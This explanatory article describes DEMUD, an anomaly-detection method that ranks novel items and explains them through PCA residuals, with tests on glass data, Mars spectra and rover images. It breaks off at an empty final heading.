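# DEMUD: Kiri Wagstaff's method for finding novel data and explaining why it is novel

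## The problem: finding the unexpected in data too large to read

DEMUD (Discovery via Eigenbasis Modeling of Uninteresting Data) is an algorithm for novelty detection, the task of finding items in a data set that differ from what people already know or have seen. It picks the item that least fits its model of what is no longer new, shows which measurements made that item stand out, adds the item to the model, and repeats. Kiri Wagstaff, Nina Lanza, David Thompson, Thomas Dietterich and Martha Gilmore described it in *Guiding Scientific Discovery with Explanations using DEMUD* (2013). Wagstaff and Thompson, at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and Dietterich, at Oregon State University, were machine-learning researchers. Lanza, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and Gilmore, at Wesleyan University, were planetary scientists, the kind of scientists the tool was meant for.

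The five researchers used "discovery" to mean a scientist learning something new about a place or a phenomenon. They distinguished this from an older use of the word in machine learning, where a program works out a scientific law from data.

### More spectra than anyone can read

Much of what scientists know about the surface of Mars comes from spectra. A spectrum is a list of light intensities, one for each narrow band of wavelengths. Minerals absorb sunlight at characteristic wavelengths, which leaves dips in the spectrum. CRISM, an instrument on the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter, detects these dips. ChemCam, on the Curiosity rover, fires a laser at rocks up to seven metres away, turning a speck of rock into glowing vapour, and records the light in 6,144 bands. Each chemical element in the vapour emits light at its own wavelengths, which produces peaks in the spectrum.

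Wagstaff, Lanza and Wiens reported in *Unusual ChemCam Targets Discovered Automatically in Curiosity's First Ninety Sols* (2014) that ChemCam collected 11,750 spectra in Curiosity's first 90 Martian days. Someone who looked at each for one minute would need about five working weeks. According to Eos, the total had passed 800,000 by January 2022, which would take more than six working years at the same pace.

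One shortcut, which scientists already use, is to compare every spectrum with those of known minerals. Wagstaff and colleagues accept this when the target is known, but they worry that it covers only a finite list of likely minerals and leaves open what else is there. Mars has since provided an example. According to UMass Amherst, an odd absorption band turned up in 2010 in CRISM data from Aram Chaos, a heavily eroded region. The researchers who eventually explained it wrote, in a passage quoted in IFLScience's *An Entirely New Mineral May Have Been Found on Mars*, that the band was "not consistent with any known minerals" and had been a puzzle for over 15 years. They found the same band at other sites, reproduced it in the laboratory and identified the material as ferric hydroxysulfate, which the lead author, Janice Bishop, told UMass Amherst is likely a new mineral. They did this without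 DEMUD, but comparison with known minerals could not have identified the material because none of them matched.

According to a 2015 Tech Briefs notice on work by Wagstaff, Thompson and Dietterich, a main obstacle to the adoption of automated analysis is the fear that it will miss an important discovery because the system's designers did not anticipate it. Training a program on examples of interesting things can increase this risk. After a scientist marks a few carbonates as "interesting", the program will rank other carbonates highly and may pass over something quite different that the scientist would also have wanted to see. The notice's term for this is "premature specialization".

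### Principal components, by way of a tailor

The alternative is to model what is ordinary and look for whatever the model fits badly. DEMUD does this with principal components, the few directions along which a set of data varies most. (An "eigenbasis" is a set of such directions.)

Suppose a tailor has recorded ten measurements, such as height, sleeve, inside leg, chest and waist, for each of several hundred customers. Tall customers tend to have long sleeves and long legs, so a single number for overall size captures much of the variation in the measurements. A second number, running from slim to stout, captures much of what remains. These two numbers are, roughly, the principal components of the tailor's records. The tailor can use them to summarize any customer as the average customer plus some amount of size and some amount of stoutness.

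Estimating all ten measurements from that summary gives a reconstruction, the model's best approximation of the customer. It will be close for most people, but for one customer it might give a sleeve of 62 cm when the real sleeve measures 70 cm. Subtracting each reconstructed measurement from the real one gives the residual, in which the sleeve's entry is 8 cm. The reconstruction error is the length of the whole residual, which combines all ten differences. A large error marks the customer as unusual, and the residual shows that the sleeve is the unusual measurement.

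A very tall man of ordinary proportions has a small error, however far he is from the average, because the size component already accounts for his height. Only an unusual combination of measurements produces a large error. The error also depends on which people's measurements the model is based on. Components computed from jockeys alone might fit a sumo wrestler very badly.

Spectra compress in much the same way. Wagstaff, Lanza and colleagues (2012) reported in a talk to the American Geophysical Union that eight components captured 90% of the variation in 110 laboratory spectra of rocks and minerals, each with 6,143 bands. They rebuilt one spectrum from the components and subtracted the result from the original. Several of the remaining peaks were at the wavelengths of aluminium, silicon, magnesium and manganese, which made them easier for a geochemist to interpret than 6,143 raw numbers.

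### What earlier detectors lacked

Researchers had used principal components to find anomalies for at least a decade before DEMUD. They generally computed the components once from the whole data set, scored every item, and read the ranked list from the top. Such a list can be repetitive. ChemCam fires dozens of shots at a single target, and if the target is odd, many of its shots will be odd in the same way. Those shots will all rank near the top, and after the first, the reader wastes time on more examples of the same anomaly.

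Astronomers had faced this problem on a larger scale. Dan Pelleg and Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon University opened *Active Learning for Anomaly and Rare-Category Detection* (2004) with a sky survey in which current theory explains 99.9% of the objects well. The rest are anomalies, and 99% of those are boring: sensor faults, satellite trails, and the spikes that a telescope's optics put around bright stars. A survey of a million objects would contain 1,000 anomalies, of which about ten would be worth studying.

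The goal of rare-category detection is to find at least one example of every class in the data with as few questions to an expert as possible. The program chooses some items, the expert says which class each belongs to, and the program uses the answers to choose more. Pelleg and Moore used a mixture model, which treats the data as several overlapping clouds of points, and chose the items that fitted each cloud worst. With this method, a person would have had to label about 250 objects in a catalogue of 1.4 million sky objects before finding one of the 24 in the smallest class.

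Three years later Jingrui He and Jaime Carbonell, in *Nearest-Neighbor-Based Active Learning for Rare Category Detection* (2007), looked instead for places where the density of the data changes suddenly, since a small, tight class raises the density around it. On a standard set of abalone measurements with 20 classes, their method needed 125 labels to find every class, while Pelleg and Moore's needed 280 and random selection 483. But the user must supply the number of classes and each rare class's share of the data beforehand. He and Carbonell showed that small errors in those shares do little harm, since understating them by 10% added only one label on the abalone data. This tolerance doesn't help a user who does not know what the data contains.

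Two later methods dropped this requirement. SEDER, which He and Carbonell published in 2009, estimates the density of the data without needing the number of classes as input. *CLOVER* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2013) does the same with less computation. For *N* items with *d* features each, the paper puts the computation required by earlier methods of this type at no less than *dN*² and by its own at *dN*^(2−1/*d*). This helps when items have only a few features, but with ChemCam's 6,144 the exponent is 1.9998 and the reduction almost disappears.

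Both methods still need a person to label each selection. Wagstaff and colleagues' main objection was that a scientist looking at something truly new often cannot say what it is. In 2010, for example, nobody could have named the mineral behind the strange band at Aram Chaos, which took another 15 years to identify.

The objection is fair but a little too sweeping. Pelleg and Moore let the expert add, refine and delete classes at will, so the expert could have used "mystery band" as a label. Wagstaff and colleagues also list the mixture-model method among those that need the number of classes in advance. When He and Carbonell compared it with their own method, they did supply that number, but Pelleg and Moore's description leaves the set of classes open. The practical part of the objection still holds, since the program can't move on until a person answers.

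Rare-category methods also look for groups of similar items, and a one-off, such as a single peculiar rock, does not belong to one. He and Carbonell distinguish rare classes, whose members resemble one another and may form compact clusters, from outliers, which are scattered. In their review *Rare Category Analysis for Complex Data* (2023), Dawei Zhou and Jingrui He add that when a rare class is spread evenly through the data, no algorithm can find it better than random sampling does.

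In 2013, Wagstaff and colleagues knew of no previous attempt to explain the choices of an anomaly detector or rare-category method, and they believed scientists would not adopt a tool whose decisions they could not understand. The closest work they could cite explained classifications. In 2010, for instance, Erik Strumbelj and colleagues had weighted the features behind individual predictions of breast cancer recurrence. Such methods need classes and labels. A decade after Wagstaff and colleagues' paper, Zhou and He devoted a section to interpreting rare categories.

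### A predecessor in radio astronomy

DEMUD's approach of modelling the uninteresting data came from radio astronomy. *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection with Adaptive Eigenbases, and Application to Radio Transients*, which Thompson and Wagstaff presented in 2011 with Walid Majid and Colorado Reed, introduced a method called SSEND. They wanted to detect fast transients, radio pulses that last from microseconds to seconds and may come from neutron stars or the centres of active galaxies. Cars, mobile phones and satellites also produce brief pulses. The talk compared the problem to telling a heart attack from a bout of hiccups, since both are abnormal but only the heart attack warrants an alarm.

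SSEND keeps two sets of principal components. It continually updates one from the incoming data to track the current background noise. The other stays fixed, and the researchers computed it from 30 hand-picked examples of man-made interference. SSEND merges the two sets and scores each new stretch of signal by its reconstruction error. A burst from a mobile phone may be rare, but it resembles the 30 examples, so the merged model reconstructs it well and it gets a low score. A pulse unlike both the background and the interference gets a high score.

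The team tried this on recordings from a Parkes radio telescope survey for pulsars, which are stars that emit radio pulses at regular intervals. They cut the recordings into 15-millisecond pieces of 576 numbers each (96 frequency channels at six moments) and kept ten components after the merger. NASA Tech Briefs (2013) reports that the method performed significantly better than the transient detectors then in use, but gives no figures. The journal version by the same four researchers, *Semi-supervised Eigenbasis novelty detection* (2012), instead uses sparse components, which draw on only a few features each and are easier to interpret.

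SSEND works when somebody can list the false alarms in advance. Radio astronomers can do this because they know what a passing satellite looks like in their data. A scientist with a new set of Mars spectra has no such list, so DEMUD uses the items it has already shown the user in place of one.

### Research that stops at the benchmark

A year before the DEMUD paper, Wagstaff published *Machine Learning that Matters* (2012), a short polemic with no algorithm or experiments. She had reviewed 152 papers from the 2011 International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main meetings. Of these, 148 contained experiments, and 34 of the 148 used only synthetic data or data sets from the UCI archive, a public collection for comparing algorithms. Only one of the 148 interpreted its results in terms of the subject the data came from. Wagstaff doesn't say what counted as interpretation,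 so the count depends on her judgment, but only a very lenient reader would have found many more.

In her best-known example, many researchers had competed to build the best classifier of irises or mushrooms from the UCI archive, with no visible effect on botany or mycology, and she asked whether scientists in those fields even needed one. She also argued that average accuracy across data sets reveals little about whether a method is useful, because 80% might be enough for sorting irises, while someone about to eat a mushroom would want 99% or better. She quoted Jaime Carbonell, who had made the same complaint about the archive in 1992 and later helped develop the nearest-neighbour method and test it on the archive's abalone data.

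Wagstaff put much of the blame on incentives. A researcher who wants to make a difference has to find a problem worth solving, collect the right data, build and test an algorithm, interpret the results with experts, and persuade people to use the method. Journals and conferences mostly rewarded building and testing the algorithm. She proposed measuring success by the money or lives saved, and having outside experts comment on new methods. Her argument was still in use in 2021, when *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* cited her remarks on irises and mushrooms in its own criticism of how the field chooses its tests.

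Wagstaff thanks Dietterich and Thompson, among others, for suggestions, and the DEMUD paper reads in places like an attempt to follow her advice. The researchers call themselves "unsatisfied with simply conducting benchmark tests". They ran a benchmark test on glass fragments from the UCI archive, then took the method to planetary scientists, who judged it against their own research goals.

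## How DEMUD ranks items and explains each choice

DEMUD begins with a singular value decomposition (SVD) of the whole data set. SVD is the matrix calculation that finds principal components. DEMUD keeps the *k* strongest components as the columns of a matrix U, and it stores the average of every feature in a list, μ. It then gives each item x a score, which is its reconstruction error:

R(x) = ‖x − (UUᵀ(x − μ) + μ)‖

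In the formula, x − μ is the item's difference from the average. Multiplying by Uᵀ reduces that difference to *k* numbers, one per component, like the tailor's amounts of size and stoutness. Multiplying by U turns those numbers back into a full set of features, and adding μ completes the reconstruction. The double bars mean the length of the residual, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

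DEMUD shows the user the item with the highest score, together with its residual. A positive entry in the residual means the feature is higher than the model's estimate, and a negative entry means it is lower. DEMUD then moves the item from the data to a set of "uninteresting" items. After the first selection, it drops the model of the whole data set and builds a new one from the single item in the uninteresting set. After each later selection, it updates U and μ and rescores all the remaining items. In the pseudocode that Wagstaff and colleagues published, the loop runs "while patience remains" and there are items left.

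When DEMUD builds a model from one item, the mean is the item itself, and subtracting it leaves no variation to describe. The model then has no components, so every other item's score is its distance from the first. The pseudocode handles this case on a separate line, though it doesn't show the subtraction explicitly.

After that, the mean moves a little with each selection. If the model already contains *n* items, the new mean is *n*/(*n*+1) times the old one plus 1/(*n*+1) times the new item. DEMUD updates the components with an incremental SVD that Lim and colleagues published in 2005 for tracking objects in video. This method adjusts the existing components for the new item and the shift in the mean instead of recomputing them.

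The released code works a little differently by default. Wagstaff, Bedell and Lee explain in *DEMUD*, the guide that comes with the code, that the program starts from the first item in the file and recomputes a full SVD of the selected items in every round. Users can choose the incremental version instead, and can also choose to start with the most anomalous item according to an SVD of the whole data set. They recommend trying the second option for more interesting results. Without it, the order of the rows in the file affects the ranking.

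Rescoring every remaining item in each round takes time. Choosing 20 items from 100,000 requires about two million scores, which is manageable, but ranking all 100,000 requires about five billion. In *Domain-Agnostic Outlier Ranking Algorithms*, Kerner, Rebbapragada and colleagues (2022) left DEMUD out of a test on 100,000 galaxies because of its computing time, even though each galaxy had only eight features.

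### What "uninteresting" means

DEMUD treats an item as "uninteresting" if the user doesn't need to see it next, so even the strangest rock in a data set becomes uninteresting once the user has seen it. Wagstaff and colleagues also apply the word to categories the user doesn't care about and to known artifacts. A user could add such items to the model before the search begins, much as SSEND's designers did with known interference, but in 2013 this was still only planned for DEMUD.

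In the interactive version that Tech Briefs described in 2015, the user reviews each selection, and only the items the user calls uninteresting update the model. If a scientist marks a carbonate as interesting, it isn't added to the model, so similar carbonates can still get high scores. The basic version adds every selection to the model, whether or not the scientist finds it interesting.

The basic version of DEMUD needs no class labels because its formula uses only the measurements. It can therefore rank a whole data set unattended, and a scientist can then look at the top of the list.

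DEMUD is poor at collecting every example of an anomaly. Kerner and colleagues, who include Wagstaff, explain that methods that score items independently cover as many outliers as possible, while DEMUD finds distinct types of outlier quickly and pushes repeats down the list. Someone who wants to remove every faulty reading from a data set should probably use one of the independent methods.

### A worked example

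Suppose that each item has three features, that *k* is 2, and that the user has already seen A (2, 0, 0) and B (0, 2, 0). The mean μ is (1, 1, 0). Two items can differ along only one line, so the model has one component, (1, −1, 0)/√2, although *k* allows two. In this model, the first feature goes down when the second goes up, and the third is always zero.

Four items remain. F is nearly a copy of D.

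| Item | Features | Score with A and B in the model | Score after D joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | (1.5, 0.5, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| D | (1, 1, 3) | 3 | selected |
| E | (3, 3, 0) | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| F | (1, 1, 2.5) | 2.5 | 0 |

C lies on the line between A and B, so the model reconstructs it exactly. E is off the line because its first two features are both high, while in the data used to fit the model, one rises only as the other falls. The model reconstructs E as the mean, (1, 1, 0), which leaves a residual of (2, 2, 0) with length √8, or 2.83. It also reconstructs D as (1, 1, 0), which leaves a residual of (0, 0, +3) with length 3. D therefore has the highest score, and DEMUD shows it to the user with the explanation that its third feature is 3 higher than expected.

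When D joins the model, the mean becomes (1, 1, 1) and the third feature becomes its own component. The model can now reconstruct F exactly, so F's score falls from 2.5 to 0. DEMUD selects E next. A method that scored every item once with the first model would have shown the user D, E and then F, which differs from D only in its slightly smaller third feature.

### Eight pieces of glass

The 2013 paper benchmarked DEMUD on 214 glass fragments from the UCI archive. Each fragment has nine features: its refractive index and the percentages of eight elements. The fragments belong to six classes: two kinds of building window, vehicle windows, containers, tableware and headlamps. The test, called class discovery, counts how many selections a method needs to find all six. With *k* = 2, DEMUD needed eight selections, while CLOVER, the best earlier method, needed 15, even with a person labelling each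 one.

This is a good result on a small test. Wagstaff and colleagues took the rival methods' figures from those methods' papers, and they reported DEMUD's result for only one value of *k*. DEMUD is deterministic, so the eight comes from a single sequence of choices, and a different first fragment might have led to a longer one.

DEMUD's explanations are more unusual than its score. Its first selection was a piece of container glass whose residuals, in percentage points, were +5.40 for potassium, −2.80 for silicon, −1.60 for sodium, and smaller amounts for the rest. Potassium makes up about 70% of the squared error, so the short explanation is that this fragment has far more potassium than the model of the whole data set can account for. The third selection was the first piece of tableware, with 5.00 points more silicon, 4.60 more sodium, and 4.50 less potassium than expected. The fourth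 and seventh selections repeated classes DEMUD had already found.

The data set dates from a 1987 paper on forensic science, where the type of a glass fragment might help solve a crime. Wagstaff and colleagues had found no machine-learning system that forensic scientists used for this, nor any discussion of what the data contained. They believed their table was the first attempt to explain the data. They couldn't tell whether DEMUD's order of discovery was typical, because papers on rival methods reported how many classes each method found but not which it found first.

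### How many components to keep

In the worked example, *k* = 2 was enough for the model to keep every component it had learned. With *k* = 1, it could have kept only one. After D is added, the three selected items vary more along the third feature than along the line from A to B, so the model would keep the third feature and drop the older component. C's score would rise from 0 to 0.71, and an exact copy of A, the first item the user saw, would score 1.41. With *k* = 2, the same thing happens one round later, after E is added. The line from A to B is then the weakest of three components, so the model drops it and C's score again rises to 0.71.

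A small *k* therefore makes DEMUD discard some information about earlier selections. Removing the limit causes a different problem, because the score becomes the distance from an item to the flat space that passes through all the earlier selections: a line through two, a plane through three, and so on. Each selection usually adds a dimension until none are left. In the example, A, B, D and E span all three dimensions, so every further item would score zero, however odd it was. With the nine glass features, this would happen after at most ten selections.

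With thousands of features, DEMUD can make many selections before it reaches this limit. In their 2014 work on ChemCam, Wagstaff and colleagues set *k* to 1,829, enough to capture 90% of the variation in the spectra. They reported ten selections after the starting spectrum. Ten items define at most nine components, so the limit had no effect on those selections.

Moderate changes to *k* may not matter much. In *Interpretable Discovery in Large Image Data Sets*, Wagstaff and Lee (2018) used *k* = 50 for a collection of images. When they varied *k* from 10 to 100, their measure of class discovery had a standard deviation of less than 1%.

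In *Visualizing Image Content to Explain Novel Image Discovery*, Lee and Wagstaff (2019) instead set *k* to its maximum, the number of features or the number of items, whichever is smaller. They wanted the best possible reconstructions and the greatest sensitivity to new content. This is reasonable within DEMUD's own loop, because the model contains only the items selected so far. But they chose the first image by taking the one with the highest error under an SVD of the whole data set. If that SVD also used the maximum *k*, it would reconstruct every image exactly, and any differences in error would come only from rounding. They also compared DEMUD with static SVD, an older method that scores every item once using a model of the whole data set, and whose scores should likewise all be zero at the maximum *k*.

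### Reading a residual with care

An item's residual depends on the order of selection because it shows how the item differs from those already in the model. If the model contained only A, B's residual would be (−2, +2, 0). If the model contained only D, B's residual would be (−1, +1, −3), although B's own values would be the same.

Wagstaff and colleagues did this deliberately, because they wanted explanations that take into account what the reader has already seen and presumably learned. But a single explanation is easy to misread on its own. DEMUD's second glass fragment, a building window, has a potassium residual of −6.10, which looks like a striking shortage. The model at that point contained only the container glass, whose potassium was 5.40 points above expectation. Most of the window's apparent shortage comes from the container's excess. The window's calcium residual of +9.20 is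 a better clue to what is unusual about it, because the container's calcium was close to what the model of the whole data set predicted.

Residuals can also spread one cause over several features. For example, the item (3, 1, 0) differs from the mean of the earlier model of A and B, (1, 1, 0), only in its first feature. But the model fits part of this difference with a component in which a high first feature goes with a low second one. The reconstruction is therefore (2, 0, 0), and the residual is (1, 1, 0). The explanation gives the first two features equal weight, even though the second is exactly average.

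The tailor would have the same problem. A customer with one very long sleeve measurement looks slightly larger overall, so the model also overestimates his height and leg measurements. Those entries in the residual are negative, even though his height and legs are ordinary.

Takeishi (2019), in *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection*, measured how often this kind of spreading hides the real cause. He fitted eight principal components to 300 cars described by 11 features, such as price, weight and engine size. He then took 87 other cars and changed one feature at a time to the highest value found among them, which gave 957 trials. The altered feature had the largest reconstruction error in only 32% of the trials, and was among the three largest in 61%. In one trial, he altered the weight, but the engine size had the largest error. When he used the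 lowest values instead, the altered feature came first 27% of the time. Picking the feature with the largest error was therefore better than guessing, which would be right about 9% of the time, but it was still usually wrong.

Takeishi's remedy uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players according to what each contributed. Here the features are the players and the reconstruction error is the winnings. The method reveals an item's features one at a time, estimates the hidden ones from their usual relationship to those already revealed, and records how much the expected error changes. A feature's Shapley value is the average change it causes over all possible orders. The number of orders grows too fast to try them all, so Takeishi sampled them at random. With this method, the altered feature ranked first in 48% of trials for either kind of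 alteration, and in the top three in 80% of trials when he had used the highest values.

That is a clear improvement, but the wrong feature still ranks first about half the time. Shapley values can also be negative, which is hard to interpret as a share of an error, and they tend to spread small amounts over many features. On ten standard anomaly data sets, Takeishi found that their correlation with the raw errors was often above 0.9. He concluded that his results did not rule out using the raw errors as explanations.

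Applying Takeishi's calculation to DEMUD would take some work, because it needs an estimate of the ordinary scatter around the components. Takeishi had data on 300 cars to estimate it from, but DEMUD's early models contain only a few items and fit them perfectly, which leaves no scatter to measure. Even with an estimate, the calculation can't always identify which feature is unusual. A and B show only that the first two features add up to 2. In (3, 1, 0) they add up to 4, and the model has no information about which of them is responsible. As the assumed scatter shrinks to zero, the Shapley values for this item also give the two features equal shares of the anomaly. The method does better when several other features agree with one another and disagree with the unusual one, as the tailor's other nine measurements would.

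### Units, noise and missing values

The score adds up squared differences, so it depends on the units of each feature. If the third feature's values in the worked example were a tenth smaller, D would score 2.7 and DEMUD would select E first. In the glass data, the largest refractive-index residual among the first examples of each class is 0.005, while the largest for an element is 9.20. In those units, the refractive index has almost no influence on what DEMUD selects, even if a glass expert would consider it very important.

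Unless the user picks another weighting, the released code weights all features equally and leaves their values unscaled, so the feature with the widest range has the most influence. Before the 2014 run, Wagstaff and colleagues rescaled the readings from each of ChemCam's three spectrometers separately, dividing them by that spectrometer's total emission. Otherwise, a bright reading in one spectrometer could have outweighed a chemically important difference in another.

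Noise is a more awkward problem, because DEMUD looks for the item its model fits worst and so readily selects corrupted data. An artifact that always looks the same does limited harm, since DEMUD shows it once and then adds it to the model. Random spikes are worse. Each falls in a different place, so adding one to the model doesn't help it reconstruct the next. Wagstaff and colleagues dealt with the spikes by replacing each ChemCam reading with the median of a window of seven neighbouring bands. This removes a spike in a single band, but would also remove a real peak that narrow. In 2013 they had listed an SVD that is less sensitive to noise as future work.

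The choice of features can introduce variation that acts much like noise. Wagstaff and Lee found that raw pixel values made DEMUD too sensitive to small changes in position and lighting, because moving an object slightly changes many pixels even when the image shows nothing new.

The released code sets missing values to zero by default, so it would treat a glass fragment with no silicon reading as glass that contains no silicon. DEMUD would probably rank the fragment near the top of the list and give a large negative residual for silicon as the explanation.

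## Tests on Mars spectra, images and a sky survey

The rarest class in the glass benchmark made up 4% of the fragments. For a harder test, Wagstaff and colleagues ran DEMUD on data in which the target mineral made up less than 0.1%. They used a single CRISM image of Nili Fossae, a region of Mars with small, isolated deposits of magnesite, a magnesium carbonate that forms in the presence of water. This was a simulated discovery, because they chose the scene with an expert's help, knowing it contained magnesite.

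### Eighteen segments of magnesite

The researchers divided the image into 26,500 segments of similar pixels, averaged the spectra within each, and filtered out random spikes. Each spectrum had 230 bands in the near infrared, from 1.1 to 2.6 micrometres (µm). Only 18 segments contained magnesite. The researchers counted how many selections each method needed to find one.

DEMUD typically needed five selections to find the magnesite. The figure given for random choice is 1,472, which is 26,500 divided by 18, but the true average is about 1,395 because a random search doesn't look at the same segment twice. Ranking the segments by their distance from the average spectrum took 7,227 selections, far worse than chance, because the magnesite was unusual without being far from the average.

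Static SVD's result depended heavily on *k*. With *k* = 2, it beat DEMUD by finding magnesite on its second selection. With *k* = 3 it needed 13 selections, and with *k* = 8 it needed 209, while DEMUD needed nine. Extra components let a model of the whole scene also describe its rarer minerals, so the errors for those minerals shrink. With *k* = 1, every method took more than 500 selections.

DEMUD's steadiness as *k* changes comes partly from its design. When it makes its fifth selection, its model has at most three components, so raising *k* above 3 should affect the first five selections only by changing the first one, which comes from the model of the whole scene. The steadiness is still an advantage, because someone who doesn't know what a scene contains can't know that 2 is the right setting for static SVD. But this test covered only one mineral in one scene, and a different target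 could have favoured a different method.

DEMUD's residual for the magnesite spectrum was large at 2.3 and 2.5 µm, where magnesite has characteristic absorption bands. The spectrum had another band at 1.9 µm, but that band appears throughout the scene. The model had already learned it from DEMUD's first four selections and reconstructed it well, leaving almost no residual there. The explanation would therefore direct an expert to the two bands characteristic of magnesite.

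The residual was also large between 1.5 and 1.8 µm, but the expert would have to ignore that range because the difference there came from the segment's overall brightness, not its minerals. Static SVD with *k* = 3 gave small residuals at every band, which left nothing to interpret.

### ChemCam spectra, on Earth and on Mars

The 2013 paper's other planetary data set contained 110 ChemCam spectra of eight types of rock and mineral, recorded in a laboratory on Earth. To test whether DEMUD's selections were varied, Wagstaff and colleagues gave a member of the ChemCam science team the first 20 selections from each of four methods, without saying which method had produced which set. The expert scored each spectrum 1 if it was redundant, 2 if it had some new features, and 3 if it was novel and possibly a new type of mineral. All four sets began with the same spectrum, so only the other 19 in each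 set counted.

DEMUD got the most 3s, but random choice was close behind. Static SVD and distance from the mean got mostly low scores. Random choice's high scores aren't very surprising, because 20 random draws would usually include at least seven of the eight types if the types were about equally common. The test shows that DEMUD avoids the repetition of static rankings, but it gives little reason to prefer DEMUD to a random sample when nothing in the data is rare. The scores also depend on one person's judgment.

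Unlike random selection, DEMUD also explains its choices. Its ninth selection was its first example of rhodochrosite, a manganese carbonate. The explanation listed more manganese than expected and less iron and magnesium. The shortages make sense because earlier selections had included siderite, an iron carbonate, and olivine, which is rich in magnesium. Many of the peaks DEMUD marked were small, and it left some of the tallest unmarked because earlier spectra had them too.

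A year later, Wagstaff and colleagues ran DEMUD on the 11,750 spectra from Curiosity's first 90 Martian days, or sols. They started the model with the most unusual spectrum according to an ordinary SVD, the twelfth laser shot at a target called Kilian. These were the next ten selections:

| Selection | Target and shot | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rocknest3_3, shot 2 | Less calcium, sodium and oxygen |
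| 2 | Epworth, shot 8 | More calcium; less sodium |
| 3 | Kam, shot 18 | More carbon, silicon and aluminium |
| 4 | Rocknest3_3, shot 22 | Less calcium and oxygen |
| 5 | Kenyon, shot 25 | More oxygen; less calcium and sodium |
| 6 | Murky, shot 19 | More magnesium |
| 7 | Rocknest3_3, shot 28 | More calcium |
| 8 | Stark, shot 48 | More carbon, silicon and oxygen; less aluminium |
| 9 | Kilian, shot 10 | Less calcium |
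| 10 | Thor_Lake, shot 34 | More barium; less calcium and potassium |

Rocknest3_3 appears three times because DEMUD ranks individual shots, and these three differed from one another. Wagstaff and colleagues concluded that the rock's composition varied from spot to spot. DEMUD's first explanation for Rocknest was "less calcium", although other researchers had found that Rocknest as a whole was high in calcium. These findings are compatible because the model then contained only the Kilian shot, so "less calcium" meant only that this spot had less calcium than Kilian did.

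Rocknest3 also has more iron than many other targets in Gale Crater, where Curiosity landed, but DEMUD's explanations never included it. Wagstaff and colleagues thought this was probably because other elements varied more than iron in these shots. The table fits that explanation, since calcium appears in seven of the ten rows and iron in none. DEMUD can easily miss a moderate excess of iron when calcium varies widely, even though a geologist might care more about the iron.

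Some selections matched what scientists had already reported, such as high calcium at Epworth and high silicon at Stark. At least one label, barium at Thor_Lake, was probably wrong. The study did not compare DEMUD with another method or count what DEMUD missed, so it is more a demonstration than a test. It does show that DEMUD could reduce 11,750 spectra to a short list that specialists considered sensible.

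### Turning residuals into pictures

Residuals are harder to read for photographs than for spectra, where each entry belongs to a wavelength. A photograph's residual is a list of pixel differences, and nearly every pixel differs. Wagstaff and Lee found a solution in 2018, and in 2019 Lee and Wagstaff developed it into DEMUD-VIS, which has three steps.

First, a neural network converts each image into a list of numbers that describes its content. The researchers used CaffeNet, which had been trained on 1.2 million photographs to classify images into 1,000 categories. They took the numbers from one of its last three layers. Layers fc6 and fc7 each give 4,096 numbers, and fc8 gives 1,000, one for each category. Second, DEMUD ranks the images using these numbers as features. Third, another network trained to recreate photographs from their features turns DEMUD's reconstruction and residual into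 pictures.

In one example, DEMUD selected a daisy from a collection of yellow objects. The picture of the reconstruction looked like a pile of lemons, which matched the daisy's colour but not its shape. The picture of the residual showed the flower's dark centre and the fine lines of its petals, with hardly any yellow.

In the third step, the picture-making network sometimes produced blank or meaningless images because a residual does not describe any real photograph. Lee and Wagstaff fixed this for fc6 by shifting the residual's average value into the range the network was trained on, but this did not fully work for fc8.

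They tested the method on 6,712 images from Curiosity, sorted into 25 classes such as ground, horizon, wheel and drill. The smallest class had 21 images and the largest 2,684. CaffeNet had not been trained on images of Mars, and it classified many pictures of the ground as sand vipers or nematode worms, and the rover's wheels as waffle irons. DEMUD can still work when these labels are wrong, as long as CaffeNet produces different numbers for different things.

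The researchers measured class discovery with the normalised area under the discovery curve. They counted the classes found so far after each of the first 300 selections and added up these counts. They then divided the total by 7,200, the total for a perfect ranking that would find a new class with each of its first 25 selections, and multiplied by 100.

DEMUD scored 93.75 with fc8, and random choice averaged 75.97. On average, DEMUD reached each class about 18 selections later than a perfect ranking would have, and random choice about 69 selections later. (These figures treat any class not found within 300 selections as found on the 301st.) DEMUD with CaffeNet's features was the only method that found all 25 classes within 300 selections. With raw pixels, DEMUD scored only 69.32, worse than random choice, so CaffeNet's features account for much of its success.

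Static SVD scored 47.17 with fc8, but this comparison is nearly meaningless because Lee and Wagstaff kept every possible component, which left static SVD with only rounding errors to rank by. The 2018 paper has a much fairer comparison, with *k* = 50. Using fc7, DEMUD scored 92.75, static SVD 74.60 and random choice 76.33. DEMUD still beat static SVD easily, by 18 points, but the gap on the same layer in 2019 was 56 points.

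DEMUD's advantage also depends on how rare the classes are. In 2018, Wagstaff and Lee took 50 pictures from each of 20 categories in ImageNet, the photograph collection used to train CaffeNet. DEMUD with fc8 scored 98.55, and random choice scored 96.35. When they cut ten of the categories to a single picture each, DEMUD fell to 81.98 and random choice to 63.94. Static SVD scored 78.18, less than four points behind DEMUD.

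#### Better discovery or clearer pictures

In the 2019 tests, layer fc8 always gave the best class discovery, but its pictures were often blurred or deformed. Layer fc6, which is closer to the original image, gave the clearest pictures. On the Mars images, switching from fc8 to fc6 lowered the score by only about two points, from 93.75 to 91.51. The score fell much further on 1,362 microscope images of stonefly larvae, from 95.37 to 67.59 over 40 selections. The larvae were of nine kinds that even trained people struggle to tell apart. The stonefly result is a clear exception to Wagstaff and Lee's optimistic 2018 statement that explanations could come together with the best discovery performance.

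DEMUD-VIS's second selection from the Mars collection was a photo of a clean ultraviolet sensor on the rover, taken on sol 36. Its fifteenth showed the same sensor on sol 808 (772 sols later), covered in dust. The reconstruction of the later photo showed the sensor clean, and the residual showed the dust. DEMUD had no dates to work with and selected the later photo only because the sensor looked so different. This was one of the most interesting finds, but it earned no credit in the class-discovery score because DEMUD had already found that class.

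The same sensitivity can expose labelling mistakes. When Lee and Wagstaff ran DEMUD-VIS on 63 ImageNet pictures labelled as tiger cubs, its ninth selection was a leopard cub.

### When the aim is to catch every outlier

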